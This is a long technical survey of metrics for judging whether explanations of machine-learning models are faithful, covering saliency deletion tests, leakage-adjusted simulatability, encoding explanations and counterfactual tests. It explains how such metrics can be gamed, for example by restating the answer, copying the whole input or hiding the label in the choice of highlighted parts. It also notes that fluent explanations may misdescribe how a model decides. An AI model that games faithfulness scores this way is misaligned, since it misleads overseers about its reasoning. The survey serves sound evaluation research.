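- It is expensive. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.
- It grades a method over a whole dataset, so it can't say whether one particular heatmap is right.
- If several parts of a picture carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone.
- The network that takes the test is not the one that the heatmaps explain.

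Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR, which retrains the model after deleting features, on a toy dataset. Each example has 16 features, given by x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, and the label is whether z is positive. Only four features contain any of the signal z. All 16 contain some of the shared noise η, which is much stronger than the signal, plus a little noise of their own, ε. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 features without signal first, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, deleting these features quickly reduced accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be deleted, which the researchers took as evidence for ROAR.

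But the least-squares model used in the experiment does rely on those 12 features. It uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four, so deleting them breaks the subtraction. The test without retraining correctly detected this reliance. ROAR correctly found that the 12 features contain no information about the label, but an explanation is supposed to describe the model.

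### Leakage through the shape of the mask

Retraining also gives the new network something extra to learn from. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, and ROAR paints that area grey. The new network can then answer correctly by looking for the grey area, so its accuracy doesn't drop and the good heatmap gets a bad score. The example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. (A method can also hide the answer in its mask on purpose, which is the subject of the next section.)

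The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One method's masks gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full pictures.

ROAD ("remove and debias") makes the missing pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages depend on one another, so ROAD solves for all of them together as a system of linear equations.

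To test the repair, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61 and retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips retraining and takes about 1% of ROAR's running time.

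The choice of what replaces deleted pixels can reverse a conclusion about which method is best. One comparison tested four variants of one gradient method by deleting the most important pixels first. SmoothGrad, a plain average over noisy copies of the image, came last when a fixed colour replaced the pixels. With ROAD's filling, it came first, and VarGrad, a kind of variant that Hooker and colleagues had recommended, came last. These rankings come from CIFAR-10, which Hooker and colleagues did not use, so they don't refute the earlier result, but they make the recommendation look fragile.

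### A random rectangle

ROAD does not fix another problem, which is that the shape of a mask can affect the score far more than whether the mask has anything to do with the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two null explanations, neither of which used the network, on photographs of 200 bird species. One removed random scattered pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total size. With 90% of the pixels gone, retrained accuracy was 62% for the scattered pixels and 5% for the rectangle, and low accuracy counts as a good ROAR score. The gap between the best and worst of Hooker and colleagues' three standard methods was about 4 points at the same removal rate, on a different set of bird photographs.

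Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so removing scattered pixels leaves enough nearby ones to guess what is missing, but removing a large rectangle can take out the whole bird. Fake-CAM ranks all but one pixel equally, so its scores depend on whether the software breaks the ties at random or row by row.

Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of real methods. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet two kinds of smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, respectively, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78. This evidence is weaker than the rectangle result because smoothing may remove noise and so make the information already in a map easier to use. This can improve the ranking of the pixels even if the map loses information overall.

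A two-pixel example isolates the problem. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second is a coin toss. One heatmap truthfully reports which pixel a given model relies on, and for some models this is the second pixel. Deleting that pixel leaves the first, which still determines the label, so the truthful map scores badly on ROAR. A constant map that marks the first pixel for every model gets a perfect score, because it describes the dataset correctly, even though it contains no information about the model.

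### Is a strange input really the problem?

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual objection is badly put. For a given trained model, confidence clearly fell because someone replaced part of the input. Asking how the model would have responded if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

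Hase and colleagues also object to deletion because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a special blank marker. The marker never appeared in that training, so the model's response to it, and therefore the score, also depends largely on how the developers set the model up and on the random numbers it started from. Hase and colleagues call this "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the score conveys something different from what people think it does.

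To fix this, they also train the model on incomplete texts. They add a second copy of each training text, with the same label, that keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but the explanation scores often changed much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of highlights found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. The earlier score was apparently high in part because inputs unlike the training data can easily push a model to extreme confidence.

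Unlike ROAR, this approach grades individual explanations of the model that someone will use. But it requires control over that model's training, so it can't be used on a model that is already trained. Researchers may also still be tempted to search for high scores. The random search, which tries many random highlights and keeps whichever scores best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

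### How reliable the rankings are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested whether the metrics rank heatmap methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They adapted reliability tests that psychologists use to check whether different examiners give the same person similar marks, with pictures in place of examiners and heatmap methods in place of people. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 if every picture produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value for any version of the metrics was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The average scores over 10,000 pictures were precise, but they were little help in predicting which method would do best on the next picture.

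Low agreement doesn't prove that the metric is at fault, since some methods may really work better on some pictures. Their result for an edge detector is harder to explain away. This simple filter outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network, yet it got the best score when they removed the least important pixels first. An edge detector gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and painting over those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. When they removed the most important pixels first, the ranking of the methods reversed. The experiment covers one small network and a few methods, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

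Mathematical requirements for heatmaps can't replace these tests. Tomsett and colleagues note that a flat heatmap, which gives every pixel the same importance, satisfies several popular requirements, such as changing smoothly with the input and being the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

### Scores that depend on the model

Even with a perfect explanation, the score depends on how the model spreads its reliance over the input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with models simple enough to have a known correct explanation. Both models add up four inputs, all equal to 1, with different weights:

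- Model 1 uses the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.
- Model 2 uses the weights 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the total fall in the output after each deletion step, averaged over all steps. A higher score is supposed to mean a better explanation. When inputs are deleted in the correct order, the total fall for model 1 after each step is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For model 2 it is 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. Both explanations are equally correct, but model 2's scores higher because model 2 relies mostly on one input. An explanation of model 2 that wrongly swaps its two most important inputs still scores 0.775, more than the perfect explanation of model 1.

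Interactions between inputs make comparing scores across models even less reliable. In another example, one model needs only one input from each of two pairs, while a second model needs both inputs from each pair. The best possible explanation of the first model scores 0.6, and the worst possible explanation of the second scores 0.65. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models.

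They propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve for that model and input: (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest). Both perfect explanations then get 1. A flat map with random tie-breaking gets 0.625 on either model before rescaling and exactly 0.5 after it, so for models like these, an explanation can get a normalised score of 0.5 without distinguishing between pixels.

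Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, since even twelve words have 479 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The number of runs of the network it needs grows with the square of the number of parts. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, searched pixel by pixel, even the narrowest search would need over a billion runs. Dividing the picture into 49 patches reduces this to 1,225, but then the size of the patches affects the result.

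### Disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use deletion and insertion widely, including on newer systems. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses them to grade heatmaps for a model that answers questions about pictures. But the same name can now refer to different measurements. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the "deletion score" is computed by removing the least important pixels first, so a high score is good. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results depend on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one.

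According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), the curves also don't measure whether an explanation distinguishes one class from a similar one, which users often want to know. A heatmap that marks a whole husky may get an excellent deletion score, because the network needs the dog's pixels to predict "husky". The same heatmap would get a similar score as an explanation of "wolf", and it doesn't show why the network chose one class over the other.

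Rong and colleagues hoped that a better filling would bring the tests closer together, but they also suggested that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) go further in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proving that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even without measurement error. In their view, "faithful" leaves three things open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

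On this account, whoever picks a metric has to justify those choices for the case at hand. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which list the principal reasons for the decision. They reconstruct the scoring rule implicit in one bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons, and find that the legal setting supports some of its choices but leaves others unjustified.

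## Explanations that restate the model's answer

A written explanation often uses words that never occur in the input, so deletion tests don't apply to it. Researchers instead show the explanation and the model's input to a simulator, which tries to predict the model's output. The simulator can be a person but is usually another language model. Simulatability is how well the simulator predicts the output, and an explanation counts as good if it improves the prediction.

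Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, give an example in which a model reads the premise "A dog running in the surf" and the hypothesis "A dog is at the beach". The model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and it answers "entailment". Compare three possible rationales:

- "Surf is waves breaking on a shore, so the dog must be at the beach."
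- "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."
- "The answer is entailment."

Some interpretability metrics score an explanation by how well it helps a simulator predict the model's answer, which is hidden from the simulator. A model could get a perfect score by writing "The answer is ..." after every prediction, even though this gives no reason for the answer. Such an explanation is worthless to a person reading it, who has usually already seen the answer. Researchers call it label leakage when an explanation gives away the answer in this way.

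### Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed the first of three repairs, LAS. Write S(x, e) = 1 if the simulator predicts the model's output correctly from the input x and the explanation e, and 0 if it doesn't. S(x) and S(e) are the same for the input alone and the explanation alone. Then:

1. For each example, compute the explanation's effect, S(x, e) − S(x). An explanation gets no credit if the simulator could guess the output without it.
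2. Put the example in the leaking group if S(e) = 1, and in the non-leaking group otherwise.
3. Average the effects within each group. LAS is the plain average of the two group averages, LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

The groups count equally regardless of size, so leaking explanations can't dominate just because there are more of them. On pairs like the one about the dog, the simulator was right 98.4% of the time with human explanations and 99.97% with one AI system's, and both had LAS scores of about 4.3 points. With another system's explanations, the simulator was right 93.7% of the time, but the LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator.

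The grouping doesn't remove the credit for leaking, though. Suppose a simulator correctly guesses 60% of a model's outputs from the input alone, and every explanation just states the answer. The simulator is then always right when it sees the explanations, so LAS₁ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, although the explanations are empty. LAS₀ is undefined because the non-leaking group has no examples. If ten explanations out of a thousand don't leak, those ten determine half of the score.

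### REV

Chen and colleagues subtract what a vacuous rationale already provides. For each example, they combine the question and the answer into one plain sentence, b. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", b says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They then train two language models to predict the answer y. One sees only b, and the other sees b and the rationale r. The score is

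REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b).

If adding the rationale raises the probability of "refrigerator" from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A rationale that only repeats b scores about 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0. Chen and colleagues found that the vacuous sentences got a low REV but a high LAS on a set of multiple-choice questions.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *RORA* that b contains the answer. If the first model can predict the answer from b with a probability of 0.99, no rationale can score more than −log 0.99, or about 0.01. REV therefore works only when the model is still uncertain of the answer after being given b. It is uncertain in the multiple-choice test, probably because it is given neither the question nor the options and has to guess whether the answer was "refrigerator" or "mushrooms". But then a rationale can score well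 just by reducing that uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues found that repeating the question scores 0.436, which is more than human-written rationales scored in either of their main tests.

### RORA

Jiang and colleagues' own score compares a model that sees the question and the rationale with one that sees only the question:

RORA = average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x).

By itself this would reward leakage as much as plain simulatability does. The repair is in how they train the model that sees the rationale:

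1. They train a deliberately weak model to predict the answer from the rationale alone. It can pick up giveaway words but is too simple to follow an argument. The words that influence it most across the whole dataset count as leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" also gets a version that says "False", but the correct label stays the same.
3. They train the final model on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to rely only on what predicts the label equally well in each version. The giveaway words no longer help.

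Deleting the words that reveal the answer would leave clues behind, as the shape of a blanked area can in a picture. In "He ___ ride a horse", the verb form "ride" suggests that the missing words were something like "did not".

### The three scores on vacuous rationales

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on yes-no questions that take several steps of reasoning and on multiple-choice questions about common sense. For the yes-no question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written rationale is that he is a person and people can ride horses. The two vacuous rationales are "The answer is True" and a statement that he could ride a horse. A fourth rationale adds "The answer is True" to the human-written one, which should change the score very little.

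| Score | Human-written | Human-written plus answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS, yes-no | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV, yes-no | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA, yes-no | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| LAS, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| REV, multiple choice | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| RORA, multiple choice | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

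The scales differ, so scores can only be compared within a row. LAS scores vacuous rationales higher than human-written ones on both datasets. REV ranks them correctly on multiple choice, but on yes-no questions it scores the bare answer highest. This is likely because the sentence about Chuck Norris never contains the word "True", so the bare answer still adds information.

RORA ranks the rationales correctly on both datasets. On the yes-no questions, the bare answer scores 0.673 without RORA's three training steps and 0.038 with them. The first score is close to log 2 (0.693), the total uncertainty in an evenly balanced yes-no question. Even with RORA, restating the question and answer scores a quarter as high as the human-written rationales on multiple-choice questions and over a third as high on yes-no questions.

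RORA's scores also match human ratings more closely than REV's do. When crowd workers rated how much new information a rationale gave, their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with RORA and 0.05 with REV. But RORA's procedure is complicated and has settings to tune. If the penalty in the third step is too strong, for example, the model unlearns useful evidence as well, and every score falls towards 0. RORA also doesn't measure whether a rationale is factually correct.

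A more basic limit is that the AI systems in this test were given the answers and then wrote rationales for them. A high RORA score therefore shows that a rationale is a good argument for an answer, but not that any model used that argument to reach it.

### Good reasons also give the answer away

It is fair to object that a good reason ought to make the answer predictable. Anyone who reads that surf breaks on a shore, and that the dog must therefore be at the beach, can tell that the answer is "entailment". Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another, and they don't consider this a fault. A metric that punished all leakage would favour reasons that stop short of their conclusion. What a metric needs to do is separate support for the answer from restatement of it, and each repair draws this line in a different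 place:

- LAS averages leaking explanations separately, but within that group it can't tell an argument from a bare answer.
- REV credits only what a rationale adds to a restatement. If the restatement already settles the answer, even an excellent argument gets nothing.
- RORA comes closest, because it targets only the giveaway words. But it finds them by correlation. If "extinct" appeared almost only in rationales for "no" answers, RORA could treat it as a leak even where it was the actual reason.

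Asking readers to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem. In Hase and colleagues' study, the best predictor of crowd workers' ratings was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone, and leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was a poor predictor. The researchers also trained models to write explanations that help the simulator, with a penalty for leaking the answer, but had limited success. In one case this cut leakage from 86% to 75%, though only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

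### Highlights that signal the answer

An explanation made only of highlighted words or pixels can also give away the model's answer. Hsia and colleagues describe a method that highlights a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. Anyone who knows this code can tell what the model predicted, even though the punctuation is no evidence of whether a reviewer liked a film.

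Software can learn such codes without anyone intending it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few parts of the input, and a predictor has to work out the label from those parts alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions, so the selector can classify the input itself and signal the result through its choice of parts. One such method, L2X, highlighted a single pixel in each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. One pixel is not enough to recognise a digit, but the selector can signal which digit it is by choosing a different pixel position for each of the ten.

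Jethani and colleagues designed a score called EVAL-X to catch explanations that encode the label in their choice of inputs. It uses a separate predictor, trained with a random half of each input hidden. Random masks carry no information about the label, so this predictor never learns the code. When it received L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, which is close to guessing. ROAR can miss such codes because it retrains a network on the explanation method's own masks, and that network can learn the code.

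They also proposed REAL-X, a method that trains its selector with a predictor like EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the regions each method highlighted showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

### A definition of encoding, and the scores that detect it

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) made the idea precise in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A highlight gives information through the values of the parts it shows and through the choice of those parts. The highlight is encoding if the choice gives information about the label that the values don't. Formally, let v be a set of parts, x_v their values, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the method picks v and 0 otherwise. The method is encoding if, for some highlights that actually occur, the label y still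 depends on E_v once x_v is known.

One constructed example uses three coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. The label matches a nine times out of ten when c is 1, and matches b equally often when c is 0. An explanation highlights whichever of a and b is relevant, but never c.

Suppose the method highlights a, and a is 1. Given only that value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 for the half of cases where a is relevant and 0.5 for the half where it isn't. Someone who knows how the method chooses what to highlight can also infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. That increase comes from information encoded in the choice of highlight. Unlike L2X's pixel, the highlighted coin is real evidence, but a reader would never learn that c matters.

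EVAL-X can also be expressed as the average log-probability of the label given only the highlighted values. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from it:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of parts, beyond their values).

They set α to 20. For the three coins, the scores work out as follows:

| Highlight | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
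|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant coin | no | best possible | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The relevant coin without c | yes | best possible | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | no | lower | −0.61 | −0.61 |

ROAR scores the first two explanations the same, because once the relevant coin is hidden, nothing that remains predicts the label. EVAL-X gives its top score to the complete explanation but ranks the encoding explanation above "always a", so the encoding explanation scores highest when a method may highlight only one part. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last.

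The same pattern appeared with real images, where a patch of colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When it could select only one patch, even REAL-X produced encoding explanations, picking the relevant animal every time and leaving out the colour.

STRIPE-X must estimate both of its terms with trained models, and it multiplies any error in the second term by 20. Puli and colleagues therefore warn that a sound explanation can get a bad score.

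They also used STRIPE-X to score highlights from the language model Llama 3. Each review described the day with one adjective and the film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the film's sentiment and for all the words it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that actually applied to the film but omitted the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the −0.69 that an explanation with no information would get.

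A highlight can pass an encoding test without being faithful. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words in each film review that were most typical of the predicted label, without looking at how the classifier had made its prediction. EVAL-X's predictor was right 83.7% of the time with ten such words and 92.4% with a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues count these highlights as encoding because their selection depends only on the predicted label. Many of them may not be encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, since a word like "superb" is real evidence of a positive review, even though the classifier may never have used it.

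### Language models as judges

Recent studies often use a large language model as the simulator, and these models can frequently do the original task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, which means they shared at least 40% of its mistakes.

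Explanations added little. One task was to identify from a biography whether its subject was a dentist, physician or surgeon. One explanation linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another listed only words that counted against that class, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Simulators averaged 0.712 with either explanation.

The usual fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn from the explanations what each class is. Poché and colleagues tested this with a null explanation that only names the class, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon", and it beat every real method. The null explanation contains nothing about how the classifier decides, but once the simulator can match Class_0 to a profession, it can do the task itself. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully help, because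 synonyms would still identify the classes. Poché and colleagues recommend including a null like this in every such comparison, and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong, since those provide more information about the particular model.

Another option is to tell the judge the model's answer from the start. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) shows the judge a passage, a question and the model's answer, then asks it to predict the model's answer to a second question about the passage. An explanation that only restates the first answer therefore gives the judge no new information. Step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the judge's exact-match rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations they wrote afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4.

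The reasoning can still leak the second answer. For example, one of the second questions asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning includes the fact that the passage contains no such office. Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama 3's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers, rather than from anything specific to Llama 3.

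## Explanations that repeat the whole input

Some tests that don't use a simulator can reward an explanation for repeating the model's input, much as simulatability can reward one for restating the model's answer. A researcher edits the input, sees whether the prediction changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions the edit.

### The Counterfactual Test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the Counterfactual Test, or CT:

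1. Run the model on an input and note its prediction.
2. Insert a word or a short phrase into the input, and ask the model for a new prediction and an explanation of it.
3. If the prediction has changed, look for the inserted text in the new explanation. If it isn't there, count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral". When the hypothesis becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicts "contradiction" and generates the explanation that a man is not a tall person. Adding "blue" changed the prediction, but the explanation doesn't mention the color.

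Atanasova and colleagues tested four kinds of model by searching for insertions that would expose such omissions. They found one for up to 37%, 52% or 59% of the test inputs, depending on the dataset. They caution that an insertion may work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. A low failure rate may also mean only that the search was weak.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can exploit the CT by repeating its entire input as the explanation. The inserted word is part of the input, so the explanation always contains it, and the model gets 0% unfaithfulness however it makes its predictions. The CT can't detect this because it ignores every insertion that left the prediction unchanged, so in classifier terms it measures only recall.

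The loophole also raises the scores of real explanations. Siegel and colleagues tested the language model Llama 2 70B on ECQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like the one about the suit. The ECQA explanations scored as more faithful on the CT, with 24.1% unfaithful compared with 29.3% for e-SNLI. But the ECQA explanations mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered, probably because the explanations were long and repeated much of the question. The model was imitating human-written explanations, which argued for the right option and against each wrong one.

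### Three scores that count needless mentions

Siegel and colleagues' repair was the Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT. It uses every insertion, and it measures influence by degree. The influence of an insertion is the total variation distance between the model's predictions before and after it:

TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute change in probability.

The total variation distance (TVD) between the model's predictions before and after a word is inserted runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) measures the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Using the TVD avoids the arbitrary cut-off in the Counterfactual Test (CT), which counts a shift from 49% to 51% as a changed prediction but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%. On the CCT, Llama 2 70B scored 0.411 on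 e-SNLI and only 0.083 on ECQA, the reverse of the CT's ranking.

The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always reveal. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which replaces the TVD with a yes or no for whether the prediction changed. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original CT.

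Their AUC-based score, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a classifier, counting each mention of an insertion as a prediction that it was influential. The true positive rate is the share of influential insertions mentioned, which equals the CT. The false positive rate is the share of other insertions mentioned. The researchers ask for explanations of several lengths, plot the two rates for each length, and take the area under the outline of the points. The outline always includes the corners for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything.

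Suppose a researcher makes 100 word insertions and 10 of them change the prediction. One model copies its whole input as its explanation. Another model's explanations mention 7 of the 10 influential words and 9 of the other 90.

| Explanation | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | CT | phi-CCT | F-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.50 |
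| Selective | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The selective explanation has a phi-CCT of (7 × 81 − 9 × 3) / √(16 × 84 × 10 × 90), or about 0.49. With a single length setting, its F-AUROC is (1 + 0.7 − 0.1) / 2, or 0.8. The explanation that repeats the whole input gets the top score on the CT. Its phi-CCT is undefined because it mentions every word, so its mentions never vary. Its F-AUROC is the lowest possible.

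### What the gameability proofs cover

Siegel and colleagues prove three results about α-gameability, where α is a score that a model can reach even though its mentions are independent of the insertions' influence:

- **The CT is 1-gameable on every dataset.** Their proof uses a model that answers at random and copies its input. The random answers aren't essential. A copied explanation mentions every insertion, and something that never varies is independent of everything else.
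- **The CCT and phi-CCT are at most 0-gameable.** If mentions are independent of influence, the covariance between them is zero. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so it tends to zero as well.
- **F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable.** Under independence, the explanation mentions the same share of influential and other insertions. Every point then lies on the diagonal of the plot, and the area is one half. Since F-AUROC can't go lower than 0.5, no stronger result is possible.

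The guarantees hold for unlimited data and are less reliable for small samples. A model that decides by coin toss whether to mention each word has about a one in six chance of mentioning at least 7 of 10 influential words, which would give it an F-AUROC of about 0.60 or more. Unlucky samples don't offset these high scores over repeated tests, because the outline never falls below the diagonal.

A metric can also close the loophole without counting mentions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores an explanation by how much it helps a predictor that already has the question, so a copy of the question should add nothing.

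### How length affects each score

Siegel and colleagues applied these scores to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Of these models, 41 were trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked them for "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanations, or gave no instruction about length. The other 34 were pretrained models, which only continue text and so imitated the examples in their prompts.

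Longer explanations tend to mention more of the input, which raises both the true and the false positive rate. The CT rewards the higher true positive rate but doesn't penalize the higher false positive rate. The correlational scores can instead favor shorter explanations. Qwen 2.5 72B appeared more faithful on both the CCT and the phi-CCT when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones.

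This happens because influential insertions are rare. With k as the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others, and TPR and FPR as the true and false positive rates, the relationship is

phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √((k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)).

Suppose a model's short explanations mention 50% of influential words and 10% of other words, while its full explanations mention 90% and 50%. The gap between the two rates is 40 percentage points in both cases.

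| Score | Short explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| phi-CCT, 50% of insertions influential | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| phi-CCT, 10% influential | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| phi-CCT, 1.4% influential | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| F-AUROC, from this length alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last phi-CCT row uses a real figure. On ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's prediction. The preference for concise explanations was also strongest on this task.

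F-AUROC gives the two lengths the same score, and a model that can produce both on request gets 0.78, because the outline then includes both points. This makes it the fairest of these scores for comparing models that tend to write explanations of different lengths. But like AUC in general, it can be high despite many false alarms when positives are rare. If 1.4% of words are influential and an explanation mentions 70% of those and 10% of the rest, its F-AUROC is 0.80, yet only 9% of the words it mentions are influential. Its phi-CCT of 0.23 better reflects the false alarms. Reporting the two rates alongside either score would remove the need to choose between the scores.

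Explanation length also complicates comparisons between kinds of model. The instruction-following models had higher phi-CCT on ECQA, but the pretrained models had higher phi-CCT on e-SNLI. The pretrained models imitated the length of the human-written examples, which were long on ECQA and short on e-SNLI. For models of the same size, much of the difference in phi-CCT came from how many words their explanations mentioned, and the models differed little in how well they picked out the influential words.

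The repairs are harder to use than the CT. A correlation needs many insertions, so it measures a model's explanations as a group, whereas the CT can identify a particular explanation that left something out. F-AUROC also needs explanations of several lengths, which pretrained models can't produce on instruction. The experiments on open models took about 80,000 hours of GPU time.

### Larger models are more faithful

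Larger models within a family tended to score higher, and all the scores rose with the models' accuracy on the tasks. F-AUROC was most closely related to accuracy, as one would expect if it removes some of the noise that length adds to the other scores.

Siegel and colleagues offer a less reassuring explanation for part of this trend. There may be one natural way to reach the right answer to a common-sense question. A capable model that has learned to write explanations people find plausible will then describe that way, and its explanation will be accurate even if the model has no insight into its own workings. The trend might not hold when a model decides in a way that people would disapprove of, which is when an overseer most needs a faithful explanation.

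### Mentioning a word doesn't explain its role

All of these scores check only whether a word appears, so an explanation can pass even if it misdescribes the word's role, like the one that got the effect of the loan applicant's postcode backwards. In the example of the blue suit, even "The colour blue is irrelevant here" would pass. A bare list of the influential words would get a perfect score. Searching for the word or its stem can also wrongly fail an explanation that uses a synonym. Siegel and colleagues tried using a language model to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

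The insertions are also only single adjectives and adverbs, so a model could learn to mention those and nothing else. And if the input already contains a good enough reason for the answer, inserting a second one won't change the prediction. A model that used and reported both reasons would lose points for mentioning the second.

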